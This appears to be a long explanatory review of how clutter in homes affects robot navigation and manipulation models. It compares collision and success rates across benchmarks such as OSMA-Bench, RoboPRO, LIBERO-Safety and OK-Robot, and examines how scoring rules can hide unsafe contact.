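| Vision-language with VoxPoser | 8 | 52.5% to 99.7% | 94.9% to 99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

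The four vision-language-action models hit the obstacle in roughly half of their successful runs, and they probably ignored what type of obstacle it was. Their negative score on the main index is weak evidence that they were more careful around bins than around babies, because the index uses only runs that every model in the group completed without contact, which left 6 of the 35 combinations. Over all runs, their scores were close to zero, between −0.054 and −0.023.

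The table also overstates the advantage of the vision-language models. They received an overhead picture of the kitchen, and VoxPoser also received a description of the objects in it, whereas the vision-language-action models relied on three cameras on the robot. Bae and colleagues therefore compare models only within each group. A robot in an occupied home rarely has an overhead view and is not given a list of the objects on the floor.

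In the best group, which used VoxPoser, all eight models kept 16 to 25 cm further from fragile objects than from robust ones, on average. But they passed 4 to 11 cm closer to people and pets than to fragile objects. The people's larger bodies may account for part of this, because they leave less room to pass. Still, the result shows that the index can be positive even when models get the most important comparison the wrong way round.

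### Knowing what needs care

The models' mistakes were not mainly failures of recognition. Bae and colleagues asked one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a suitable distance and speed for each obstacle, without asking it to plan the journey. Its answers followed the caution order almost perfectly, with an index of 0.98. When the same model had to write the whole VoxPoser program, the index was 0.45 for the values in its code and 0.38 for the robot's movement.

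Safety reminders in the prompt raised the index for movement slightly, to between 0.39 and 0.51. Asking for the values separately and then inserting them into the program brought the index for values back up to 0.97, but the index for movement stayed at 0.39.

The remaining problem was that the robot was supposed to slow down only in areas it already avoided. In one example, the program set a minimum distance of 50 cm from a crawling baby and a speed limit of 40% of normal within 30 cm. The robot never reached the slowdown area in any run with these versions of the program, so the chosen speeds had no effect.

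A robot passing half a metre from a real baby has reason to slow down, because the baby can crawl that far while the robot is passing. Slowing down may be unnecessary in the simulation, where the baby never moves.

Bae and colleagues then had the model choose the distance first and set the slow area to match. The slower speed took effect in 59% of runs, and the movement index rose to 0.58. The share of runs completed without contact fell from 98.6% to 95.7%.

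Some of the new failures came from too much caution. When the team repeated the test with different colours and materials in the same kitchens, 24 runs that had succeeded in one style failed in the other. All 24 involved a baby, child, dog or cat, and in 15 of them the robot ran out of time without touching anything. These runs lower the success rate just as much as runs in which the robot gets lost. The change of style also moved another version's collision-free success rate from 88.6% to 98.2%, so results from one style may not hold in another.

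Vision-language-action models were harder to improve. Bae and colleagues gave one of them, π0.5-OpenTau, instructions such as "Be very careful" or to slow down and keep its distance. Collision-free success fell from 38.7% to 35.7% with the first instruction and 34.7% with the second. Another approach generated four possible movements at a time and used a separate vision-language model to choose the safest. This raised collision-free success from 37.9% to 44.6%, but the index fell from −0.06 to −0.20. The four options typically differed by only about 10 cm, so there was often no cautious one to choose.

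These models also contain some of the knowledge that their movements don't reflect. GR00T N1.5 is built around a vision-language model that stayed unchanged while the rest of the system was trained to move. When Bae and colleagues restored this component's ability to produce text and asked it for distances and speeds, its answers had an index of 0.57, while the complete system's movements had a negative index.

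All of this evidence comes from compact models with publicly available weights, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Bae and colleagues chose them because a home robot may have to run its model on board and keep its images private. The experiment does not test larger commercial models, which might do better.

### Missing objects and missing caution

The three benchmarks reveal two failures that need different remedies. The first is that a scan can lack obstacles, such as a suitcase in the hallway, so the robot never practises going round them. The second is that the robot can move without enough caution. It may see a child and plan a path that avoids contact, but still pass at full speed a few centimetres away.

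| Benchmark | Scenes | What it adds | Can the robot touch it? | Does the kind of object affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Gibson | Scanned buildings | Movable furniture and ten floor objects | Yes | Only through mass and force |
| R2R-UNO | Photographs of scanned buildings | One to three blocked connections | No | No |
| OSMA-Bench | Synthetic kitchens | One obstacle near the route | Yes | Yes, through three caution tiers |

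Adding objects to the scenes supplies only the missing geometry. DUET recovered most of its lost success after training with blocked routes, but nothing in that training taught it to be gentler with a dog than with a basket. Adding many more toys and babies to the training scenes would not teach the robot this either if its reward depended only on reaching the goal.

A general rule against contact helps more but solves only part of the problem. Pham and colleagues added a software guard that checks each forward step and blocks it if the robot would end up within 5 cm of an obstacle, or if the same step has already failed. The guard needs no retraining, but it applies the same 5 cm limit to every obstacle, whether a sofa or a sleeping cat. With sliding switched off, it cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points in five systems.

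The Interactive Gibson results suggest a way to train robots to be cautious. The robots in that study changed their routes when the penalty for contact changed, and their input included the class of each object. A higher penalty for touching a vase than a cushion might therefore teach them to treat the two differently. This is a conjecture, because Xia and colleagues used the same penalty for every object.

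Caution tiers have limits in a cluttered home. OSMA-Bench puts cardboard boxes in the lowest tier, which is sensible for a single box on a kitchen floor, but a box in a hoarded living room may be holding up a stack of others. Bae and colleagues state that their order applies only within the benchmark. None of the three benchmarks adds a loose cable, a rug edge or a puddle to the floor, though these are some of the best-known hazards in occupied homes.

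### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

To isolate the effect of clutter on a physical robot, testers would have to run the same robot along the same route through a room before and after putting the belongings back. None of the results below comes from such a comparison, but they show how often current robots hit things outside a simulator.

Robots can collide with things even without clutter. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) reports trials of several general-purpose navigation models on real robots, without extra training for the test sites. In an ordinary office corridor, three of the models, CrossFormer, NoMaD and NaviBridger, kept moving along the intended path but failed to avoid collisions or recognise the goal. If these models had been tested only in a crowded living room, testers would probably have attributed the failures to clutter.

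Better navigation doesn't always mean fewer collisions either. In *MemVLN* (2026), a humanoid robot followed spoken-style directions in 30 runs per version of the system. Extra training on 24 real demonstrations raised the number of successful runs from 12 to 14, while the collision rate stayed at 46.7%. The gain of two runs could easily be chance, and there is no sign that the training made the robot safer.

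Homes with their everyday belongings are beginning to appear in such tests. *LIVIN* uses its digital replicas of lived-in homes to test simulated humanoids on long routes, and reports the average number of collisions as well as the success rate. The best system, which used GPT-6 Astra, reached the goal in 41.48% of runs. Belongings on the floor can't explain all of its failures, because a walking robot and long directions make the task harder even in an empty house. *TANGO* (2026), a system for guiding humanoids through cluttered spaces, also measures collisions separately in its physical trials.

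The most detailed physical comparison is by Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They ran two systems for 100 episodes each on a wheeled robot in ten places, including homes, laboratories, cafés and a garden.

| System | Sensors | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Collision rate on the robot |
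|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusVLN | One colour camera | 61% | 22% | 51% |
| CLASH | Panoramic camera and a laser scanner | 66% | 51% | 7% |

A change in the rules, rather than harder rooms, explains some of the drop from 61% to 22%. Wang and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the robot hit something, which the usual simulator tests do not do. JanusVLN had a collision rate of 51%, so it could not have succeeded in more than 49% of episodes, however well it followed directions.

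Both systems drove in the same places, so the gap between their collision rates doesn't measure the effect of clutter. The systems also differed in their cameras, maps and planning, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the laser scanner either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they consider the scanner and its map a substantial reason for the lower collision rate. They also saw no clear advantage in homes over the other sites, even though most of the training scenes are homes.

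In CLASH, the robot hit nothing in eight of the ten places. In the other two, it ran into parts of stairs that were below the height of its laser scan. These collisions are the experiment's most informative result about floor clutter, because a shoe or a pet bowl would also be below that height.

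## RoboPRO: robot arms trained in clean scenes and tested in clutter

Hong and colleagues compared robots trained with and without blocked routes, but their robots could not touch anything. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with robot arms, in a simulator that records contact. Its scenes have clutter on desks, worktops and shelves.

The benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. Sixty need a single action, such as taking an apple out of the sink. The other 20 chain two to four actions, such as opening a cabinet, taking out an item, closing the cabinet and putting it on a shelf. The rooms are computer models with realistic furniture, not scans of real buildings.

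A clean scene contains only the furniture and the objects that the task requires. A cluttered scene also has 6 to 15 distractors, which play no part in the task. Some are short, such as staplers and tissue boxes, but about 70% are tall, such as bottles and plant pots. The software places them at least 5 cm apart in the space that the arm sweeps through in a standard demonstration of the task. The robot therefore has to steer round them to succeed safely.

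Li and colleagues used a motion planner, which computes paths around obstacles, to generate 16,000 demonstrations, 100 clean and 100 cluttered for each task. They trained three vision-language-action models (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA) on the full set. Each model then attempted every task 20 times in clean scenes and 20 times in clutter, for a total of 1,600 runs in each condition.

### Unsafe contact in RoboPRO

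A run counts as a collision if either of these things happens:

- An object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).
- The robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar.

Brushing a bottle without shifting it doesn't count as a collision, but sliding it 2 cm does. The rule doesn't grade collisions by severity, so a run in which the robot knocks five bottles to the floor counts the same as one in which it slides a tissue box 2 cm.

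### Results in clean and cluttered scenes

| Model | Scenes | Success rate | Collision-free success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Clean | 70% | 66% | 12% |
| π0.5 | Cluttered | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| π0 | Clean | 60% | 56% | 15% |
| π0 | Cluttered | 47% | 33% | 45% |
| X-VLA | Clean | 50% | 47% | 9% |
| X-VLA | Cluttered | 40% | 28% | 39% |

π0.5's success rate falls by 9 percentage points in clutter, while its collision-free success rate falls by 18 points and its collision rate nearly triples. The share of trials in which it completes the task but collides with something therefore rises by about 9 points.

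| Outcome of 100 runs with π0.5 | Clean | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|
| Success without unsafe contact | 66 | 48 |
| Success with unsafe contact | 4 | 13 |
| Failure with unsafe contact | 8 | 19 |
| Failure without unsafe contact | 22 | 20 |

The success rate is the sum of the first two rows. Clutter removes 18 safe successes and adds 9 unsafe ones, so the success rate shows only half of the loss in safe successes. It also treats all failures the same, although a robot that stops short of the shelf does less damage than one that knocks over a plant pot on the way. Failures without contact hardly changed, so almost all of π0.5's extra trouble in clutter involved contact. The contact may not have caused the failures, since a robot that has already gone wrong may hit things afterwards.

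The additional collisions were with loose objects. The robot moved a loose object in 3% of runs in clean scenes and in 27% to 37% of runs in clutter, depending on the model. The share of runs with forceful contact with furniture stayed about the same.

The gap between success and collision-free success was widest in the larger kitchen, which has a refrigerator, deep cabinets and storage baskets. There, clutter reduced X-VLA's success rate only from 75% to 65%, but it reduced the collision-free success rate from 68% to 33%. About half of X-VLA's successes amid the clutter included an unsafe contact.

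The collision rate of π0.5 also rose with task length, from 19% for single actions to 32% for chains of actions, across clean and cluttered scenes combined. The whole increase came from failed runs. Clearing a table is a long chain of actions, so the rate for single actions probably understates the risk in housework.

The three models ranked in the same order in clean and cluttered scenes for both kinds of success, so a developer could have used clean tests to pick the most capable model. Clean tests were less dependable for comparing collision rates, since X-VLA had the lowest rate in clean scenes but π0.5 had the lowest in clutter. This may be because X-VLA fails more often, and an arm that never gets near the shelf has fewer chances to hit anything on it.

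### Training on clean demonstrations alone

All of these models had trained in clutter, so the results may overstate how well a robot trained only in tidy rooms would perform. Li and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on four mixtures of demonstrations and comparing the four versions on 12 tasks of medium difficulty, three from each setting.

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Collision-free success, cluttered scenes |
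|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 clean and 4,000 cluttered | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| 8,000 clean and 8,000 cluttered | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

In clutter, the version trained only on clean demonstrations lost two thirds of its success, while the version trained only on cluttered ones lost about a sixth and succeeded more than twice as often.

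Each success rate in the table is based on 240 test runs, 20 per task. Chance could easily produce a 5-point difference, such as the one between cluttered training and the equal mix in cluttered scenes, but could not plausibly produce the 32-point difference between clean and cluttered training. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

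The RoboPRO experiment closely resembles training on tidy homes. The clean-only and clutter-only versions had the same design, tasks, furniture and number of demonstrations, but differed in whether loose objects stood in the way and in how the demonstrated arm moved around them. A home scanned after tidying differs from its everyday state in a similar way.

Testing only in clean scenes can mislead a developer. In clean scenes, the version trained only in clean scenes scored 4.5 points higher than the version trained only in clutter. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a developer who saw only those results would have had no reason to prefer the clutter-trained version, which copes far better with clutter.

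Mixed training avoids most of this trade-off. The equal mix did at least as well in clean scenes as clean-only training, despite using half as many clean demonstrations. By contrast, the navigation system DUET did worse on clear routes after simple mixed training.

### More completed tasks, but not clearly more care

Cluttered training raised collision-free success from 15.8% to 38.3%, mostly because the robot completed more tasks. The share of successes without unsafe contact (collision-free success divided by success in clutter) was 66% after clean training, 69% after cluttered training and 72% after the equal mix.

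This calculation may hide some improvement. The clean-only version probably succeeded mainly in the easiest cluttered scenes, where contact was easiest to avoid, while the others also completed harder ones. The published comparison doesn't include collision rates for the four versions, which would help test this.

The clean and cluttered demonstrations differ in how the arm moves as well as in what the camera sees. In a clean scene the planner can often move the arm directly to the target, while in a cluttered one it has to take a detour. The version trained only on clean scenes may have failed because of the extra objects in the camera images, because its training included no detours, or both.

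The distinction matters little for prediction, since a robot that trains in tidy homes encounters neither the objects nor the detours around them. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a developer who pastes pictures of bottles into clean training images adds the objects without teaching the arm to go around them.

### Why six objects may be enough

Most of the decline appeared by six distractors, the lowest number tested. From clean scenes to those with six distractors, collision-free success fell by 16 points for π0.5 and 21 points for X-VLA, and collision rates roughly tripled. From 6 to 15 distractors, success stayed roughly level and collision rates rose only slightly, to 37% for π0.5 and 38% for X-VLA. π0.5 did better than X-VLA at every density on all three measures.

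Li and colleagues didn't test one to five distractors, so the damage could begin with the first bottle. The placement rule is a likely reason for the plateau. If every distractor stands in the arm's usual path, a few are enough to block the direct route, and the next few block a route the arm already can't use.

The type of object mattered much less than its presence. When Li and colleagues introduced unfamiliar obstacles, targets and materials, success rates changed by no more than 1 point on average, although collision rates rose by 3 to 5 points for π0.5 and π0. The small change in success suggests that developers who train a robot in clutter don't need to show it every object it might encounter. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 6 to 8 points. These tests didn't include the clean-only version of π0.5.

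### Objects placed at random

RoboPRO arranges its distractors to obstruct the robot, so its collision rates may be higher than they would be on an ordinary kitchen worktop. However, its distractors never touch one another. On tables like those of the Los Angeles families, an arm that lifts one bill may drag others with it or catch a charger's cable.

An earlier study, *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025), tests part of this objection. The researchers put 1 to 12 household objects at random positions within the robot's working area, leaving space around the target and hiding no more than half of it from the robot's camera. Across 6,000 simulated scenes, the success rate fell from 71% to 47% for π0, from 74% to 48% for another model, CogACT, and from 59% to 24% for a third, SpatialVLA. Success can therefore drop sharply even when objects are not deliberately placed in the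 robot's way.

Part of the drop came from runs in which the robot picked up the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon or a blue tin of meat instead of a green drinks can. This mistake would not show up in a collision rate if the robot touched nothing else. Success levelled off after about five distractors, so a few objects caused most of the drop, as in RoboPRO.

Rasouli and colleagues also measured clutter differently from the HM3D team. They calculated how much colour, contrast and edge direction varied in two pictures of the scene, one from the robot's viewpoint and one from above. Success generally fell as this score rose. A patterned tablecloth could raise the score without getting in the arm's way, but unlike HM3D's clutter score, this one has at least been compared with robot performance.

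The team repeated the experiment with a physical arm in 216 set-ups, each with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors. They first trained π0 on 42 demonstrations of each skill without distractors, then added 45 per skill, most or all of them with distractors.

| Training of the physical arm | Success rate | Collision-free success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 47% | 33% | 38% |
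| With distractor demonstrations added | 65% | 48% | 27% |

These results are the best evidence that RoboPRO's training effect extends beyond simulation. One weakness is that the second version had about twice as many demonstrations, and extra clean ones might also have helped. The share of successes without contact again barely changed, from 70% to 74%.

The two studies are not independent, because both come from Huawei's laboratory in Canada and share several authors. Neither took place in an actual home.

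### Tests by other research groups

In *VLSA*, a separate study, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between success and safety. They added everyday objects to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in which, they noted, the arm rarely hits anything. They placed the objects either close to the target or directly in the arm's path.

A version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO succeeded in 58% of these runs but avoided collisions in only 17%. Even if every collision-free run succeeded, 41 of every 58 successes (about 70%) involved a collision. Hu and colleagues didn't run the same model without the obstacles, so it's unclear how much the obstacles lowered its success rate. For comparison, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LIBERO-Plus* that reported success rates for such models exceed 95% on manipulation benchmarks.

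Hu and colleagues then added a safety layer that needs no retraining. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, depth sensors locate it, and software encloses both the object and the robot's hand in imaginary ellipsoids. The layer changes the arm's command as little as possible while keeping to this limit:

dh/dt ≥ −10h

Here h is the distance between the two ellipsoids in metres, and dh/dt is how fast that distance changes. At 1 cm, the hand may approach at no more than 0.1 m/s. At 2 mm the limit is 0.02 m/s, and at zero the hand can't move any closer.

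The share of runs without a collision rose from 17% to 69%, and the success rate rose from 58% to 68%. Avoiding collisions helped the robot finish its task, partly because an obstacle it knocks over can hide the target. However, the layer has a serious limitation in a cluttered home because it only keeps the hand from hitting one object. With 15 bottles on the worktop, the hand would be unprotected against 14 of them, and the forearm could hit any of them.

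Training can also produce much lower collision rates than RoboPRO's. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 490 collision-free demonstrations per task, all checked by people. At the easiest level of the tasks that test only tabletop obstacles, π0.5 succeeded in 58% of runs and had a collision in only 2.7%. Any safety violation ended the run as a failure, so this success rate is more comparable to RoboPRO's collision-free success rate than to its ordinary one.

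About 39% of the runs failed without a collision, typically because the arm stopped too cautiously, wavered until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects, the collision rate more than doubled to 6.3%. That is still low, but belongings in an occupied home move every day.

Cui and colleagues also removed the obstacles to see whether π0.5 would still detour around the empty space. In the example they show, the arm went straight to the target. This agrees with the good performance of RoboPRO's clutter-only version in clean scenes. But Cui and colleagues give no success or collision rate for the test, so their benchmark doesn't provide a second measurement of the difference between clean and cluttered scenes.

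Other benchmarks train in easy scenes and test in harder ones, but their published averages mix clutter with other difficulties:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Arena*, train models only on the easiest level and report a cumulative safety cost beside the success rate. They also separate safety tasks from tasks with distractors. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports results that put π0.5 at 69% success on the easiest level and 26% on the hardest, but these averages include tasks with long sequences of actions and unfamiliar objects.
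- *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) describes the usual procedure for RoboTwin 2.0, another benchmark for two-armed robots. Models train on 50 clean demonstrations per task, and the harder test adds clutter, new textures, different lighting and changes in table height all at once. The system in that paper succeeded in 55% of such runs on 20 tasks. The clutter's share of the failures is unknown.

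### A one-centimetre nudge

RoboPRO's collision rate does not measure injuries, since its scenes contain no people. The harm a collision could cause also depends on the object and where it is. Moving a box of tissues by 2 cm is harmless, but moving a full cup of tea that far could scald someone if the cup is at the edge of the table.

The definition of contact also changes the results. In clutter, π0 had a success rate of 47% in both RoboPRO and the simulated scenes of *Distracted Robot*. Its collision-free success rate was 33% in RoboPRO but 9% in the earlier study, which counted any touch of a distractor as a collision. The scenes and training differed too, so the definition may explain only part of the gap, and the two collision-free rates can't be compared directly.

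*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for scoring the consequences of contact, since a robot picking something up from a bed may touch the mattress harmlessly. In its tests on household tasks in the simulator BEHAVIOR-1K, a robot loses points if it drops an object such as a chopping board or moves it more than 10 cm. That limit is ten times RoboPRO's, although the two teams share members. A glass that slides 3 cm across a table without falling counts as unsafe under RoboPRO's rule but acceptable under this one.

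Collision counts can also miss harm. RoboPRO's object rule covers only non-target objects, so a robot dropping the plate it is carrying does not necessarily count as a collision. In the BEHAVIOR-1K study, the two leading systems mishandled target objects in most of the 20 tasks examined. One robot dropped a kitchen mixer and still earned full credit under the original scoring for putting it in the cabinet. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks more broadly for often reducing safety to occasional collisions or inferring it from task success.

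The BEHAVIOR-1K robots often hit furniture and other objects even though their scenes were generally uncluttered. Some of the danger was therefore present in tidy rooms, as it was for the navigation systems in unmodified Matterport3D buildings. RoboPRO's clean scenes provide a baseline for measuring how much danger clutter adds. π0.5 had a collision rate of 12% in clean scenes, and clutter raised it by 20 percentage points.

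## Robots tried in people's homes

RoboPRO's designers chose which bottles stood on the worktop, but in a real home the robot encounters whatever the residents have left out, unless somebody tidies first. In one of the best-documented trials, *OK-Robot*, Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) tested their robot in ten New York homes. They reported that it completed 58.5% of its tasks in the homes as the team found them and 82.4% after the team had cleaned up.

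The team also dropped many of the harder objects between the first round and the last, which explains most of the gap between the two figures. The gap is therefore not a direct measure of how much clutter worsens a robot's performance.

### How OK-Robot works

OK-Robot is now mainly of historical interest as a design. It combines models that other groups had trained to recognise and grasp objects, and it needs no further training in a new home. The machine is a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with one arm. Given an instruction such as "pick up the red towel and drop it in the cloth bin", it works in five steps:

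1. A person films the room with an iPhone for less than a minute, and software turns the video into a 3D map that records what each object looks like.
2. The robot searches the map for the place that best matches the words "red towel".
3. It drives to within arm's length of that place.
4. A grasping model proposes ways to grip the objects in view, and the robot picks one that falls on the towel.
5. It drives to the bin, holds the towel above it and opens the gripper.

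The route planner treats anything between a set floor height and a set ceiling height as an obstacle. It ignores objects lower than the floor setting, so a cable on the carpet is probably missing from the route map, much as a shoe can count as floor in Habitat. The planner also keeps the robot's centre 20 cm from every mapped obstacle, so it only routes the robot between two piles of boxes if the gap is more than 40 cm wide.

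The map doesn't change after the scan. If a resident leaves a bag in the hallway an hour later, the map still shows an empty hallway. Liu and colleagues list this among the system's main limitations, since small things move in a home every day.

### The homes and the objects

Friends and colleagues of the researchers hosted the trials. Liu and colleagues describe the homes as natural and cluttered, but they don't count the belongings in them or report whether the hosts tidied up beforehand. People who know roboticists may also differ from other residents in age, income and living space.

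In each home, the team chose 16 to 19 objects on the spot that would fit in the gripper, including shampoo bottles, an inhaler, a muffin and a pair of tangled earphones. A language model wrote the descriptions so that the researchers couldn't phrase them in the robot's favour. The robot attempted the objects one after another, and nobody reset the room between attempts.

After this first round, the team cleaned up twice and repeated the test each time. The table gives the share of attempts that failed at each of the two main stages.

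| Round | Failed to find the object | Failed to grasp it |
|---|---|---|
| Home as found | 15% | 25% |
| After the first clean-up | 12% | 16% |
| After the second clean-up | 4% | 13% |

Failures while putting the object down were rare and stayed about the same.

The first column counts navigation failures, which are cases where the map had not located the object. Liu and colleagues checked this before sending the robot to each object, so the study contains little evidence about driving through clutter. The paper mentions that the robot's small wheels sometimes struggled at the edge between carpet and bare floor.

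Grasping was the weaker stage even after the clean-ups. Once the robot had found the right object, it gripped it about 71% of the time in untouched homes and about 86% after the second clean-up. Two of the problems had little to do with clutter. Flat objects such as books and chocolate bars were hard to lift with two fingers, and the depth camera did not measure transparent objects reliably.

### What the clean-up changed

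When the team cleaned up, it cleared the space around objects, but it also made changes that aren't tidying in the ordinary sense. It moved objects to places that were easier to reach, improved some of the descriptions, and left out objects that were ambiguous, too large, too slippery or too transparent.

Liu and colleagues published the outcome of every attempt, so the effect of the choice of objects can be separated from the effect of the other changes. The first round had 171 objects, and the last used only 88 of them. The robot had already succeeded with 67 of those 88 (76%) before anybody cleaned up. It had succeeded with only about 40% of the 83 objects that the team left out.

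Leaving out the harder objects therefore accounts for roughly 18 of the 24 percentage points between 58.5% and 82.4%. The cleared surroundings, easier positions and better descriptions must together account for the remaining 6.

| Result with the same 88 objects | Succeeded after the second clean-up | Failed after the second clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the untouched home | 56 | 11 |
| Failed in the untouched home | 16 | 5 |

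Sixteen objects went from failure to success, and 11 went from success to failure. If the clean-up had made no difference and each of those 27 changes was equally likely to be in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time.

These counts may be off by one or two, because the list doesn't exactly reproduce the published percentages. For the last round, the list gives 72 successes out of 88, or 81.8%, which is close enough to confirm the published 82.4%.

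The comparison could also understate the effect of tidying. If the team tended to keep objects because the robot had just succeeded with them, some of those successes were luck, and the robot would have done worse on a second attempt in the untouched home. The first attempts would then be too high a baseline for measuring the gain from tidying. The true effect is probably between 6 and 24 points, and this experiment can't narrow that range. A better test would use the same objects in the same places, clear only what lies around them, and repeat each attempt several times.

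Differences between homes were larger than the average effect of cleaning up. In one untouched home the robot succeeded with 14 of 17 objects, which matches its average in the cleaned homes, but in another it succeeded with 5. A developer who had tested the robot only in the first home might have concluded that clutter was no problem.

### Contact that nobody scored

Liu and colleagues did not report a collision rate and mention collisions only as reasons for failed grasps. The arm follows a fixed approach instead of planning a path around nearby things, so it sometimes hits a small obstacle. If the arm knocked over a bottle and still picked up the target, the attempt would count as a success.

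The gripper approaches in smaller and smaller movements, which helps it avoid toppling light objects. As another precaution, the arm folds in before the robot drives off.

As another precaution, the robot releases objects about 20 cm above a surface to avoid hitting it. This is harmless for a towel but may be risky for cups and bowls, which were also among the test objects. The published list records whether the robot completed the task, but not whether anything broke.

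The team also ran the system in a Pittsburgh kitchen that was in daily use and much more cluttered than the New York homes, and in a large test apartment in Fremont, California. The robot picked up and dropped several objects there, including a stuffed lion and a toy drill. Liu and colleagues give no success rate for either place, so these runs show that the system can work in a busier home but not how often it does.

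### π0.5 in three unfamiliar homes

OK-Robot needed a scan and a chain of separate programs. Vision-language-action models have since replaced this design in much of the research on household robots. Physical Intelligence, which developed the model π0.5, includes homes among the "messy" environments where it wants robots to work. It described π0.5 as "far from perfect".

The company's paper *π0.5* (2025) reports trials in three real homes that were not in the training data. Two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in a sink, placed an item in a drawer and moved laundry to a basket. Many jobs took two to five minutes, and the model generated the intermediate steps itself. The robots did well in all three homes. This was a clear advance on earlier models, which developers usually tested in rooms that resembled their training data.

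The description of the trials doesn't identify who lived in the homes or whether anybody tidied them. It is more specific about how each task started:

- The dish task began with four items near the sink.
- The drawer task began with one item on the countertop.
- The laundry task began with one piece of clothing on the floor.

The homes may have contained many other belongings, but the test specified which objects were scored. In an occupied bedroom, the piece of clothing might lie under a school bag, on top of a charging cable or in a heap with other clothes.

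### What the score leaves out

The score measures progress through a task. In the dish task, the robot earns one point for each item it picks up and another for each item it places in the sink, up to eight points. A robot that picks up all four items, puts three in the sink and drops the fourth on the floor scores 7 out of 8, or 88%. It would score the same if it also knocked a glass off the counter, because the rules don't deduct points for damage.

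A separate safety system might have caught some of these contacts, but the robots didn't have one. The model sent target positions to the arms and speeds to the wheels 50 times a second, and simple controllers carried them out without planning a path or detecting collisions. Avoiding a glass therefore depended on the model. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, π0.5 had an unsafe contact in about a third of runs, though RoboPRO used a different robot and different training.

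Two choices in the handling of data could also affect safety, although neither was a safety measure:

- For the final stage of training, the developers kept only successful robot demonstrations below a certain length. Slow, careful movement around an obstacle takes longer, so the filter may have removed some of the most cautious examples.
- In the evaluation, they excluded episodes that someone had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or "other causes". If an operator ever stopped a robot just before it hit something, that episode could have dropped out of the results.

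Both effects are possible, but the paper gives no numbers with which to test them.

### More homes in training

The trials support the view that tidy training scenes matter less than they seem to. The developers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different training examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock rooms generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

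Training in many locations can make up for a lack of experience in a particular home, at least for completing tasks. However, the experiment varied the number of training locations, not how untidy they were, so a hundred staged kitchens would count the same as a hundred kitchens at breakfast time. The developers also had about 400 hours of demonstrations from mobile robots working in physical rooms, which a static scan can't supply.

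The developers ran most of the paper's comparisons in the mock rooms because they are easier to control. They found the results representative of those in the three real homes. This agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that mock rooms resemble homes where residents' things lie wherever they left them, because the team used the same starting conditions in both settings.

One test came closer to everyday surface clutter. The developers put five objects on a kitchen counter and asked the robot for one that was further away than the other four. A robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right object only about 20% of the time. The developers measured whether the robot chose the right object and whether it put it in the right place, but not whether it knocked the nearer objects on the way.

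### π0.7 and the quality label

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a successor to earlier models that the company says can follow new instructions and use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The paper reports that the model can carry out open-ended instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and that it can load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coaches it step by step in spoken-style language. These claims are about competence and don't establish how often the arm touches something it shouldn't.

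The more interesting change for safety is in the training data. π0.5's final training stage discarded failed demonstrations, while π0.7 also learns from failures and clumsy attempts. To keep the model from copying them, people score each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark segments in which the robot made a mistake. Each recording also has a label for its length. An operator can request high quality while the robot works, which steers the model toward the movements in the best recordings.

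The same labels could teach robots to be careful around clutter if the people who assign them counted every toppled bottle as a mistake. Ai and colleagues give failed grasps and wrong steps as examples of mistakes. They also observe that faster recordings are often better because they tend to contain fewer errors. That makes sense for folding a shirt, but in a crowded hallway the best recording may be a slow one, and an operator who asks for both speed and quality could be making incompatible requests.

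### Counting the damage in simulation

No home trial described here measures how often a π0.5-style robot damages things while doing housework. The nearest evidence is the simulated BEHAVIOR-1K study by Rasouli and colleagues, which tested two systems built on π0.5. They had finished first and second in a 2025 competition.

Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the winning system, ten for each of 50 household tasks, and noted why it failed. Failed grasps were the most widespread problem. The robot almost always collided with objects it wasn't handling, such as the table it was supposed to put the plates on. Some errors had nothing to do with obstacles, such as putting a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

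To include damage in the score, Rasouli and colleagues adjusted the usual measure, which is the share of a task's goals that the robot has achieved at the end:

safety score = (1/N) × Σ gᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

N is the number of goals, and gᵢ, pᵢ and hᵢ are each 1 or 0. gᵢ is 1 if the robot achieved goal i, pᵢ is 0 if an object that should stand upright ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees, and hᵢ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled the object. In one run, the robot put three appliances in a cabinet but left the door open, achieving three of its four goals, or 0.75. It had dropped one appliance on the way, so its safety score was 0.5.

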